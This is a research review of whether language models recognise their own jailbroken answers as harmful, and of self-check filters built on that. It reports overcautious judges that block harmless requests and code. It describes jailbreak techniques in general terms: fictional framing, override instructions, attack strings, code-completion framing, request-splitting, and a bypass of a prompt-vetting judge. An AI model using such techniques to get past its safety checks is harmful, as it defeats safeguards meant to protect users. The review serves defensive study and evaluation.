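# Language models judging their own jailbroken outputs as harmful

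## What is being tested when a jailbroken model judges its own answer?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies build chat assistants on these models and train them to refuse requests for help with violence, weapons, fraud and similar harms. Users have found inputs, known as jailbreaks, that get past this training and lead the model to write a harmful answer. If someone then gives the same model that answer and asks whether it is harmful, the model may well answer yes. Researchers have studied this mismatch since at least 2023, partly because it suggests a simple safeguard and partly because it is odd.

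In these experiments, a writer produces an answer and a judge labels a text as harmful or harmless. In an early and simple version, *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) pasted the writer's answer into a fixed prompt that told the judge to answer yes or no to whether the text contained harmful content. The judge could be a different model or another instance of the writer. When the writer and judge are the same model, the verdict is a self-judgment.

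### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

Developers first pre-train a model on a vast amount of text, from which it learns general patterns. They then fine-tune it on narrower material and often add reinforcement learning, in which feedback makes some kinds of response more likely and others less. Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Pre-training text includes many toxic passages, as Phute and colleagues point out, so a model can already write harmful material before safety training begins. The success of jailbreaks suggests that much of this ability survives the training.

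The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Here it means an input that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it would normally refuse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, because the harmful intent stays the same and only the framing changes. The framing may be a role-play, a hypothetical scenario or an instruction to disregard earlier instructions. Other attacks leave the request as it is and add a string of characters that a computer search has found to work.

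A model may answer some harmful requests without a jailbreak, so the word "normally" in that definition needs checking. The engineering consortium MLCommons does this by sending each request to a model twice, once plainly and once in jailbreak form, and scoring both answers by the same rules (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). If a model responds safely to 90% of the plain requests and 70% of the jailbreak versions, the difference of 20 percentage points, called the Resilience Gap, can be attributed to the attacks.

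Developers do not rely on training alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence in depth, a strategy that combines safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring. A judge that checks answers before the user sees them is a deployment safeguard.

### One set of weights, no memory

A model judging its own jailbroken answer processes that answer as input text, with no memory of having written it. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a deployed model applies the same weights to whatever text it receives. Conversations do not change them. When a chat product appears to remember something, the software around the model has stored earlier text and included it in the model's input again.

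This holds even inside a single conversation. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as independent and stateless. Its service can store a conversation for a developer, but the model still receives the earlier turns as input, and OpenAI bills for them as such. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the same default, in which the developer sends the full history with every request.

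"The same model" here means the same weights. The judge reads the answer as new text, with no memory of writing it. Any connection between the writer's behaviour and the judge's verdict must come from their shared weights or from the text the judge reads.

Messages under the model's name in a transcript need not come from the model, and Anthropic tells developers that they can write such messages themselves. An experimenter can therefore show a model someone else's text as its own earlier answer, or its own answer as someone else's. Reasoning models write out working before they answer, and whether that working is still visible at a later turn depends on the settings and on what the developer passes back. So two tests that both question the model "in the same conversation" may give it different evidence.

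### What the judge reads, and when

The meaning of a verdict depends on which text experimenters give the judge and when they ask it to judge.

The judge can read the request, the answer or both. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin et al., 2024) tried all three and compared how much computation they need. Judging the request alone needs the least, because a system can block the request before a model generates an answer. But the judge then reads the attacker's own words, including the jailbreak. This also isn't strictly self-judgment, because the user wrote the request. It does allow a comparison between how a model labels a request and how it responds to that request.

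If the judge sees only the answer, the system must generate a full answer that it may then discard, but the attacker can influence the judge only through what the writer produces. The judge also lacks context. "Yes, every Tuesday afternoon" might tell someone when a library opens or when a particular house is empty, and no reader could tell which from the answer alone.

Giving the judge both the request and the answer solves that problem, but the judge then has the most text to read and is exposed to the attacker's words again. It also becomes unclear what the verdict refers to when a harmful request is followed by a polite refusal. Brown and colleagues labelled a sample harmful whenever the request in it was harmful. Maple and colleagues score only the response and use the request as background, for instance to work out what an ambiguous "it" refers to. A judge that calls the refusal harmless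 would therefore be wrong by Brown and colleagues' labels but right by Maple and colleagues'.

Experimenters can also choose when to ask for the verdict. They can ask in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains the text to judge but not the exchange that produced it, as Phute and colleagues did. They can ask in a later turn of the original conversation, where the model sees the jailbreak and the answer appears as its own. Or they can instruct the model beforehand to write an answer and then assess it in the same reply, so that it receives no new input between the answer and the verdict. Developers can put such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that an application places before the user's message.

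If a model calls its own answer harmless in a later turn of the same conversation, it may not class the text as harmful even without a jailbreak, or the earlier jailbreak may still be influencing its verdict. Showing the model only the answer in a fresh context rules out the second explanation, but including the request does not, because the request contains the jailbreak.

### Three rates

Almost every experiment on the subject reports some mixture of three figures. An invented example shows how they fit together.

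Say an attacker sends a model, the writer, 100 harmful requests, each with a jailbreak. The writer gives harmful answers to 50 and refuses the rest. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer counted as harmful, so here it is 50%. The experimenter then gives the judge those 50 harmful answers and 50 harmless answers to ordinary questions.

| | Judge labels it harmful | Judge labels it harmless |
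|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful texts | 45 | 5 |
| 50 harmless texts | 4 | 46 |

The detection rate, often called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that the judge labels harmful, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that the judge labels harmful, here 4 out of 50, or 8%. With only 50 texts in each group, a single text changes either rate by two percentage points.

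If the system blocks whatever the judge labels harmful, only 5 harmful answers get through, and the attack success rate falls from 50% to 5%. Brown and colleagues use this combined rate for the writer and judge. A paper may instead report the writer's rate alone, and the two can differ widely.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. A judge that labelled everything harmful would detect 100% of harmful texts and be useless. The mix of texts also matters, because far less than half of real traffic is harmful. Given 10,000 harmless answers and 10 harmful ones, the judge from the table would block about 800 harmless answers to stop 9 harmful ones.

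### Who decides that an answer is harmful

A person or program must sort the answers into harmful and harmless before any of these rates can be calculated. Maple and colleagues complain that the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any answer in which the model does not openly refuse. Others require a substantive attempt to respond, and still others require a response that achieves the harmful aim. The same set of answers can yield quite different success rates under these definitions.

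The cheapest method is to check each answer against a list of refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30. An answer counts as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of them, is at least ten characters long and does not begin with an error or block message from the provider. The check is free and instant and gives the same result every time, which helps in a study with about 215,000 responses. Brown and colleagues also treated an answer without refusal words as harmful.

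Such a list can detect the wording of a refusal but not harm. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from their children. Any reader would call that a refusal, but it contains no stock phrase, so phrase matching records a jailbreak. It also records nonsense and off-topic answers as jailbreaks when they contain no stock phrase.

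*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses four classes for its human labels: refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent. A word list tends to lump the last three together as non-refusals. It also mistakes an answer for a refusal when the answer apologises, uses one of the listed phrases and then supplies what the user wanted.

These errors can make a model look worse at judging its own answers than it is. In the invented example, a word list might have picked out the 50 "harmful" answers, 10 of which were really off-topic or garbled. A judge that labels 38 of the 40 harmful answers harmful and the other 10 harmless has a true detection rate of 95%, but the study would report 76% (38 out of 50) because it counts ten correct verdicts as misses. The study would also report an attack success rate of 50% when the true rate was 40%.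 If the word list instead misses harmful answers that are wrapped in apologies and disclaimers, and the judge also finds those answers hard, the study will overstate the judge's detection rate.

Human labels are the usual reference, but Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that they are slow and expensive to collect. They also need a rule for the cases in between. In one dataset that Mu uses, three people labelled each of 400 request-and-answer pairs as failed, partially successful or successful, and the majority label stood. Mu counted "partially successful" as a success. Maple and colleagues try to keep such cases visible by giving each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. The two scores can therefore capture a response that condemns an act but still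 explains how to carry it out.

The remaining option is to have software assess the answer's meaning. Some studies use moderation tools that detect toxic language, but Mu points out that a toxic answer can fail to address the request, while a dangerous one can be polite. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) adds that irrelevant matter such as code snippets and role-play text makes these tools less accurate. Other studies train a classifier to judge the answers, or ask a general language model to apply a rubric. StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

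A model in this position also makes mistakes. In another example from Davis and colleagues, the user asked for help using hijacked devices to mine cryptocurrency. The answer opened with "Certainly" but then explained how to investigate a compromised wallet, the opposite of what the user wanted. The scoring model still marked it as a successful jailbreak.

This method creates a further problem in experiments on self-judgment. If one model decides which answers are harmful and another acts as the judge, a high detection rate may show only that the two models agree. If the same model does both jobs, the rate measures little more than its consistency with itself. Human labels avoid this circularity, but the samples are usually small and sometimes easy to judge. For Llama 2, one of their two models, Phute and colleagues picked out explicitly harmful answers by hand, which makes the labels reliable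 but leaves doubtful cases out of the test.

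## Does a model that complied then call its own answer harmful?

In the first direct test, two chat models labelled 96% to 98% of their own harmful answers as harmful. Phute and colleagues collected the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, then gave each answer back to the model that had written it.

### Fifty harmful answers from each model

The requests came from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests that many jailbreak studies use. Phute and colleagues reworded them to get past the models' safety training. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in detail when the request had a hypothetical or fictional frame, or seemed to serve a good purpose. Llama 2 complied when the researchers steered it into continuing a sentence agreeing to help. They collected 50 harmful answers from each model and added 50 harmless ones.

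They then pasted each answer, without its request, into the yes-or-no question in a fresh context. Llama 2 did not always keep to the two permitted replies, so the researchers sorted the replies by hand. Each model also judged the other's answers. These are the results for prompts that put the question after the text, which produced fewer errors than putting it first:

| Judge | Writer | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
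|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% |

GPT-3.5 missed one of its own harmful answers and flagged nothing harmless. Llama 2 detected just as many, but its detection rate means less because it flagged so much harmless text that it would catch most harmful answers whoever wrote them. It labelled every harmful answer from GPT-3.5 harmful, along with more than a third of the harmless ones. When the question came first, it flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet.

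Llama 2's 9% rate must come from some number of harmless texts other than 50, since four texts out of 50 would make 8% and five would make 10%. Phute and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. It hardly changes the result, but the counts are small.

Nothing in the table suggests that a model has special insight into its own writing. Each judge identified 49 of its own 50 harmful answers and all 50 of the other model's. The paper's subtitle claims that language models "know they are being tricked", but each judge saw only the finished answer, without the request or the trick that produced it.

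### What 49 out of 50 can support

Fifty texts leave a wide margin of error. For a judge that catches 49 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from roughly 89% to 99.9%. The interval stops at 89% because a judge with that true rate would catch at least 49 texts in only about one in forty such tests, which is the conventional cutoff. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms on 50 harmless answers, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. So the data are consistent with both a judge that misses one harmful answer in a thousand and one that misses one in ten.

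The interval is also valid only if the 50 answers are a fair sample of the harmful answers a jailbreak produces, and for Llama 2 they were not. When Phute and colleagues gave Llama 2 the task as plain sentence completion, it did not refuse but often kept up the agreeable tone without writing anything harmful, so they hand-picked the explicit answers. This selection probably raised the detection rate, because explicit answers are presumably the easiest for a judge to recognise. The size of the increase cannot be calculated from the 50 texts.

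The range of attacks was also narrow. Phute and colleagues tried to reproduce the best-known automated attack, which uses a computer search to find attack strings, but the search was unstable and never found a string that worked. All their harmful answers came from prompts that people had written.

Phute and colleagues report that attack success fell to "virtually 0", a phrase that also appears in the abstract of their 2024 poster in the Tiny Papers session of ICLR, a machine learning conference. But calculating an attack success rate requires the number of attempts, and they do not report how many requests it took to collect the 50 answers. They instead measured the share of harmful answers that the judge missed, which was 2% to 4%.

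### A stronger attack

Brown and colleagues did get the automated attack to work. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and used the search to find strings that made three open models comply. One was Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters and fairly weak safety training. The strings raised the number of requests Vicuna answered from 4 to 95, and the number Llama 2 answered from 0 to 45.

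Each model then judged its own answers without seeing the requests. This check cut the attack success rate from 95% to 0% for Vicuna and from 45% to 1% for Llama 2. When the judge also saw the request, the rates were 3% and 2%. The attacker had designed these strings only to make the model comply, so the results apply to an attacker who does not know about the judge.

Vicuna was easy to jailbreak, but it was far better than commercial moderation tools at identifying its own harmful answers. On the same answers, OpenAI's moderation service left attack success at 86%, Google's Perspective at 60% and Microsoft's Azure service at 56%. Brown and colleagues conclude that the strings get past a model's training to refuse but leave its ability to classify harmful text intact.

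The design gives some support to that conclusion. A judge that reads only the answer does not see the attack string unless the answer repeats it, so it must be responding to something in the answer, not to the string's strange appearance.

What the judge detects may be quite easy to spot, though. The search looks for strings that make the model begin by agreeing to the request, and a sample answer in the paper's appendix opens by restating the harmful task in plain words, which makes it an easy test for a judge.

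### Does the drop to zero hold up?

Brown and colleagues scored answers by checking for refusal words, so Vicuna's 95 answers may include a few that were garbled or off-topic. A judge that flagged only harmful answers would have passed these, and they would have counted as successful attacks. The recorded attack success rate was 0%, so either all 95 answers were harmful or the judge flagged some that were not.

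The scoring can also hide the judge's misses when a harmful answer opens with an apology, and such answers do seem to exist. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) scored the same kind of check in two ways, with a list of refusal phrases and with GPT-4 ratings from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). For one attack on Vicuna, the phrase list counted 12% of the final answers as harmful, and the average rating was 1.60. If GPT-4 had given a 5 to each of those 12% and a 1 to every other answer, the average would have been only 1.48, so it must have given more than 1 to some answers that the list counted as refusals.

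Researchers have since become more cautious about this method. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven models, includes a phrase-based score only for comparison because that method has known defects. Its main score comes from another language model, whose judgments have not yet been checked against human labels either.

Some of the numbers in Brown and colleagues' paper also fit together badly. Besides attack success, they report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with every miss and every false alarm:

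F1 = 100 × 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Vicuna scores 88.9 when judging its own answers to requests with attack strings. It probably missed a few of the 95 harmful answers, although an attack success rate of 0% requires it to catch them all. If it had caught all 95, a score of 88.9 would need about 24 false alarms. But the appendix says that these scores cover harmful requests, and only 5 of the 100 answers were refusals, so at most 5 could be false alarms.

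The same table gives identical scores to two judges, Llama 2 and its successor Llama 3, in all nine combinations of writer and setting. Their scores differ in the tables for requests without a trained string, so someone probably copied one set of rows over the other. Another table gives the writers' undefended attack success rates, which cannot depend on the judge, but the rates listed for OpenAI's service differ from those for the other judges. These errors don't directly affect the drop from 95% to 0%, but they are a reason to rerun the experiment before relying on the exact figures. The large fall in attack success is a more reliable finding than the zero.

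### Harmless requests with an attack string

A different problem affects the version in which the judge reads only the request. Brown and colleagues wrote 100 harmless requests with GPT-4's help, on subjects such as making coffee and planning a camping trip. They gave these to the judges as they were, then with the plain string of exclamation marks from which the search starts, and then with a finished attack string. These are the false alarm rates:

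| Judge | No string | Starting string | Attack string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

Three of the four judges rejected every request that carried an attack string, whether the request was harmful or harmless. Their perfect detection rates therefore don't show whether they noticed the harm, since a judge that rejected anything ending in a strange string of characters would have scored the same. GPT-4 discriminated to some extent, flagging 99% of the harmful requests and 68% of the harmless ones.

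Brown and colleagues are unsure whether these count as mistakes. The string does no damage on a harmless request, but someone put it there, and it would cause harm if attached to a different one. A company running a filter might be happy to block it. But the result provides almost no evidence that a model recognises harm, and the 91% for Vicuna is hard to defend either way, because exclamation marks are not an attack.

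This table also lists the moderation services, and at least one of its figures for Azure looks wrong. It gives Azure a false alarm rate of 100% on harmless requests with an attack string, but an F1 score of 5.83 on harmful requests with an attack string, which corresponds to catching 3 out of 100. A tool that reacted to the string should have flagged both groups, and a tool that ignored it should have flagged few of the harmless requests. The error may extend to other entries in the column.

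When the judge reads only the answer, the paper gives no false alarm rate for harmless requests that carried a string. For ordinary harmless requests, its scores work out to 3 false alarms in 100 for Vicuna judging itself and none for Llama 2. Llama 2 did far worse with Phute and colleagues' question, but that question was worded differently, and answers such as instructions for salsa dancing are easy to recognize as harmless.

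### What happened when other teams ran the check

Two other research groups have used Phute and colleagues' check as a baseline for their own defences. They had some reason to show that their own methods were better, but they tested the check against a wider range of attacks than either of the original papers did.

Xu and colleagues also used Vicuna and Llama 2. On Vicuna, the check cut the success rate of five of the six attacks from between 40% and 100% to between 4% and 16%. The rate fell only from 100% to 88% for the sixth attack, which wraps the request in layers of fiction. Some of those misses may be correct judgments, since an answer that is half story may not be very harmful. Even without a defence, GPT-4 gave the fictional answers a middling average score of 3.62, compared with more than 4.6 for three of the other attacks. Xu and colleagues found that 12% of attacks using the search-based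 strings still succeeded on each model, compared with the 0% and 1% that Brown and colleagues reported.

Xu and colleagues tested the models, with the self-check in place, on MT-Bench, which scores ordinary helpfulness out of 10. Vicuna's score fell only from 6.70 to 6.48, but Llama 2's fell from 6.38 to 1.31. They attribute Llama 2's drop to the judge frequently labelling harmless answers harmful, which agrees with its record in the original test. The 98% detection rate, the older of the two results on Llama 2, therefore comes from a judge that would be unusable in practice.

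Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, extended the check to six models from 2024. They ran seven jailbreak methods on the three open models and two on the three commercial ones, using 50 harmful requests per method. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of successful attacks that the check stopped.

| Model | Attack success without check | With check | Share stopped |
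|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 74% | 25% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 67% | 29% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57% | 7% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 8% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 26% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 15% |

These rates are well below 96% to 98% and vary widely between models. They also come from a phrase list, which has the faults already described. Ding and colleagues added ratings by GPT-4o on the same 1 to 5 scale, which help separate real misses from scoring errors.

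The worst case was an attack that presents the harmful request as code to complete. With the check in place, it still succeeded 86% of the time on Gemma 2, 82% on Qwen2.5 and 26% on Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's average rating across all of Qwen2.5's answers was 4.10. If the blocked answers scored 1, those that got through averaged almost 4.8, so the judge was passing text that GPT-4o rated extremely harmful. The answers to this attack take the form of code, and the judge's question seems to work much less well on code than on plain instructions.

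Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted most of the attacks, giving only 13 answers that counted as harmful in 100 attempts, and the check stopped 2 of them. The ratings again suggest that most of the 13 were seriously harmful. Selection may explain the low detection rate. If a model refuses whatever it recognises as harmful, the few harmful answers it does write will tend to be ones it fails to recognise, and it is likely to misjudge them for the same reason when it checks them. In that case, a high detection rate on an easily jailbroken model like Vicuna would be a poor guide to the rate on a well-defended one. Thirteen answers from one model are too few to settle this. The check stopped 92% of the answers from GPT-4o mini, which was almost undefended against the same two attacks.

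It is not entirely clear whether the judge in this experiment read the model's responses or the user's prompts. Ding and colleagues describe the check as an assessment of responses, but the template in their appendix has a slot for the user's prompt. If they inserted the prompt, the table shows how well each model judges requests, and is weaker evidence of whether it recognises its own answers as harmful. The slot may be mislabelled, since other templates in the same appendix use the same one.

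The check also lowered scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPT-4o's score fell from 90% to 74%, and Llama 3.1's from 75% to 59%. Ding and colleagues suggest that the check misclassified harmless requests. Judges more capable than Llama 2 can apparently make this mistake too, at least with this wording.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most newer work tests old or very small models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, tests a self-evaluation defence on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from 2024. Nine attacks had an average success rate of 17.78%, ranging from 0% to 44%, a spread as wide as the one Ding and colleagues found. GPT-5-mini scored the results and people then checked them, which is stricter than matching against a list of phrases. Llama 3.1 refused 5.2% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous with the defence and 8% without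 it, so the severe false-alarm problem seen with Llama 2 did not appear here.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) covers models from 2025. Of the defences it compared, a method called self-defence gave the lowest vulnerability, with 0% for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 and for a 1.5-billion-weight version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and about 9.5% for the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2. These results are encouraging for such small models, but they measure the whole system, which can reach 0% because the writer refuses, because the judge catches every harmful answer, or because the judge also blocks harmless text. The small DeepSeek-R1 was already close to zero when the only defence was a warning in its system prompt, so self-judgment may have had little room to lower its vulnerability further.

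No published study appears to have repeated Phute and colleagues' or Brown and colleagues' experiment on a large model released in 2025 or 2026. Such a study would collect the model's own jailbroken answers, have people label them, and report how often the model detects the harmful ones and raises false alarms when it judges them in a fresh context. Ding and colleagues came close with the full-size DeepSeek-R1, which gave harmful answers to 84% of their attacks when undefended. They tested five defences on it, but not self-judgment.

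## How is self-judgment turned into a safeguard?

A developer can have a model check its own draft and, if the model labels the draft harmful, withhold it and send a refusal instead. This self-check filter is easy to build because it needs no training, only another call to a model the developer already runs. It uses more compute, however, because every message passes through a model twice.

### From request to release or refusal

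The simplest version, the one Phute and colleagues proposed, has five steps:

1. The user's request goes to the writer, along with any jailbreak it contains.
2. The writer drafts an answer, and the software holds it back.
3. The software pastes the draft into a fixed judging prompt and gives it to the judge in a fresh context.
4. The judge replies that the text is harmful or harmless.
5. The software releases a harmless draft and replaces a harmful one with a stock refusal.

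*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes a filter that restricts the judge to two fixed sentences, one for each verdict, so that software can recognise the reply. Judges don't always use these sentences. Phute and colleagues could sort Llama 2's stray replies by hand, but a live system has to handle them automatically.

Newer models that reason before answering can cause false alarms in another way. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, warns that a reasoning model may use up its token limit before it reaches a yes or no. The toolkit then receives an empty reply, treats the text being checked as unsafe and blocks it. The default limit is 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), and NVIDIA tells developers to set one large enough for the model's usual reasoning. Blocking is the cautious choice,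 but it can stop a harmless question for reasons unrelated to the model's judgment. A verdict that requires hundreds of tokens of reasoning also takes more computation than a one-word reply.

### Before, during or after the answer

The computation a check requires depends on how much text the judge reads, but the delay depends mostly on when the judge reads it. Suppose a model starts writing immediately and takes 10 seconds to finish an answer, and a verdict takes half a second.

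| What the judge reads | First words can appear after | Answer complete after | Does the attacker's text reach the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, before the writer starts | 0.5 s | 10.5 s | Yes |
| Request, while the writer works | 0.5 s | 10 s | Yes |
| Answer | 10.5 s | 10.5 s | Only what the writer repeats |
| Request and answer | 10.5 s | 10.5 s | Yes |

Most chat products show an answer as the model writes it. If a filter must check the finished answer first, the user waits 10 seconds to see any text instead of half a second. The system could check the answer in pieces, but the early part of a harmful answer may look harmless on its own.

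Checking the request while the model writes its answer avoids the half-second delay at the end, but it wastes whatever the model has written if the verdict is "harmful". The judge also has to read the answer itself to catch a harmful response to a request that looked innocent.

### A proposal from December 2022

On 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, Armstrong and Gorman (2022) proposed in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* that a second, separate language model should vet each prompt before ChatGPT received it. They tried the idea with ChatGPT in both roles. A fixed prompt told the judge to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of AI, and added that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts it would see. The judge had to answer yes or no to passing the prompt on, then explain its answer. If the answer was no, the user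 would get an error message. They also suggested adding another judge to vet prompts aimed at the first one.

Armstrong and Gorman tested the judge informally. It rejected a harmful request written as a poem and another embedded in a story, and it allowed a question about the time of day. They estimated a 95% chance that someone would break their exact version within a week and a 70% chance that some variant would help with the safety of AI short of superintelligence.

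Commenters found most of the weaknesses. Beth Barnes posted prompts that got past the judge by blurring the line between the user's text and the judge's own instructions. Armstrong suggested marking off the user's text with a random string, but Barnes doubted this would work in a long prompt. Another reader tried four harmless creative requests, including one to retell Beowulf as a television theme song, and the judge rejected them all. A third thought the check might double the cost of each query. Robert Miles pointed out that a judge which gives its verdict before its explanation can't use the explanation to reach the verdict, and Armstrong agreed to change the order.

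One commenter noted that OpenAI already seemed to send every ChatGPT prompt to a separate moderation model. So the choice between prompting a general model to judge and using a model built for moderation existed from the start.

### SelfDefend: two copies at once

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) checks each request while a model writes the answer. It sends the request to two instances of a model. One answers as usual, but the system holds back its answer. The other receives the request inside a detection prompt that tells it to reply "No" if it finds nothing wrong. If it replies "No", the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the system refuses and tells the user which part of the request broke the rules. In the basic set-up, both instances use the same weights.

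Wang and colleagues wrote two detection prompts. The direct prompt asks the judge to quote any part of the text that might violate its safety policies or show an intention to jailbreak. The intent prompt, which includes two worked examples, asks the judge to summarise in one sentence what the user really wants and then to judge that summary. It is meant for attacks with no openly harmful wording, such as those that break a request into innocent-looking pieces.

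The tests covered both prompts, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each guarding itself. The attacks were 1,000 jailbreaks that people had written and shared, 315 harmful questions in Bengali, and eight automated methods with 100 harmful requests each. The tests also included 805 ordinary requests. The attack figures below are averages over the ten kinds of attack, each counted equally.

| | No check | Direct prompt | Intent prompt |
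|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: attack success rate | 65% | 60% | 24% |
| GPT-4: attack success rate | 32% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5: ordinary requests answered | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-4: ordinary requests answered | 97% | 95% | 97% |

With the direct prompt, GPT-3.5 let through 98% of the human-written jailbreaks as a guard, although it answered only 26% of them as a chatbot. The guard let through more than the chatbot answered on nine of the ten attacks, and the two tied on the tenth. So asking a model for a verdict does not necessarily bring out better judgment than talking to it normally. Having GPT-3.5 state the user's intent first made it far stricter, while GPT-4 did better without that step. Wang and colleagues think that the direct prompt relies on the model's own ability to tell harmful text from harmless and so suits stronger models, and that the intent prompt supports the reasoning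 of weaker ones.

Even with the intent prompt, the check only reduced the success rate of the attack that splits requests into pieces from 78% to 71% on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4, the direct prompt reduced it from 74% to 4%.

The two copies also tend to fail on the same requests. In one of the automated attacks, another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. GPT-4 answered 33 of the 100 rewritten requests, and its direct check missed 11. It answered 10 of those 11, when about 4 would be expected if the two kinds of failure were independent. This could mean that a request that fools the model in one role tends to fool it in the other. Alternatively, some rewritten requests may have lost their harmful content, in which case the judge was right to pass them and the writer was right to answer. Wang and colleagues mostly counted an attack as successful if the response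 contained no refusal phrases, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The extra delay is the total time with the check minus the time the answering model needs alone. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt, more than 95% of ordinary requests had no extra delay. The exception was GPT-3.5 with the intent prompt, at about 80%. For jailbreaks, the average extra delay was 0.06 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 0.35 seconds with GPT-4. The delay is probably longer with GPT-4 because it often refuses in a few words, so the user has to wait for the check to finish after the refusal is already written.

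This measure seems to run to the end of the answer, which makes the system look slightly better than it is. A product that streams its answer must still hold back the first words until the verdict arrives, as in the second row of the earlier table. The wait is short for a one-word "No" but longer with the intent prompt, which makes the judge write a summary first.

GPT-4 was expensive, and a company with its own model might not want to send its users' messages to OpenAI, so Wang and colleagues trained a cheaper guard. They took the opening messages of 38,961 conversations in which people had tried to provoke an AI assistant, ran them through GPT-4 with each detection prompt, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to reproduce GPT-4's replies. With the intent prompt, this guard reduced the average success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 to 13%, compared with 24% when GPT-3.5 guarded itself.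 For attacks on GPT-4, the rate was 9%, compared with 5% when GPT-4 guarded itself with the direct prompt. Averaged over attacks and ordinary requests, the guard added 0.08 seconds of delay with the intent prompt and 0.03 seconds with the direct prompt.

The training messages were all in English, which left the small model weak in Bengali. Judging on its own, it let through 58% of the harmful Bengali questions with the intent prompt and about 75% with the direct prompt. Wang and colleagues still recommend a dedicated guard over a second copy of the model that writes the answers, so in the version of SelfDefend they would deploy, one model judges another.

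### Self-Guard: training the writer to label its answers

A developer can also train the model to label its own answers. Self-Guard, which Zezhong Wang and co-workers published in 2024, does this in two stages. The first teaches the model to tell harmful text from harmless text. The second teaches it to end every answer with a tag that labels the answer harmful or harmless, so no judging prompt is needed. The software reads the tag, then either removes it and releases the answer or replaces the answer with a refusal.

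The group reported that the trained model resisted jailbreaks, kept its general abilities and did not refuse harmless requests more often. Some of the failures they examined were harmless answers to harmful requests, which a user would hardly consider failures.

The tag adds almost no computation to an answer, which is the method's main advantage over a second call. But the developer has to retrain the model, so a business that rents a closed model from another company can't use the method. The software still can't release an answer until the tag arrives at the end. The model also assigns the tag with the jailbreak still in its context, whereas Phute and colleagues' judge was never given the jailbreak.

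A newer method with the same name, *Self-Guard* (2026), instead steers a reasoning model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, towards safe behaviour. Unlike tagging, this creates a risk that someone with access to the activations could reverse the steering and make the model easier to jailbreak.

### Self-checks in NeMo Guardrails

Developers can take a filter from a toolkit instead of writing one. NVIDIA offers an input check, which reads the user's message, and an output check, which reads the model's reply. A developer turns each on in a configuration file and supplies the judging prompt. NVIDIA provides simple and complex sample prompts but tells developers to treat them only as a starting point.

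The simple output prompt shows the judge only the reply and asks whether it is illegal, unethical or harmful to anyone. The complex prompt also shows the user's message, and it requires the reply to be helpful, polite and uncontroversial and to answer the user. A strict judge would block a polite refusal because it doesn't answer the user, but this does little damage because the block only replaces one refusal with another.

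The complex input prompt is more troublesome because it tells the judge to block any message that contains code, garbled language or a request to impersonate someone. A judge that followed these rules perfectly would block any programmer who pasted in code to debug, and NVIDIA's own measurements suggest that the prompt does make the judge block legitimate messages.

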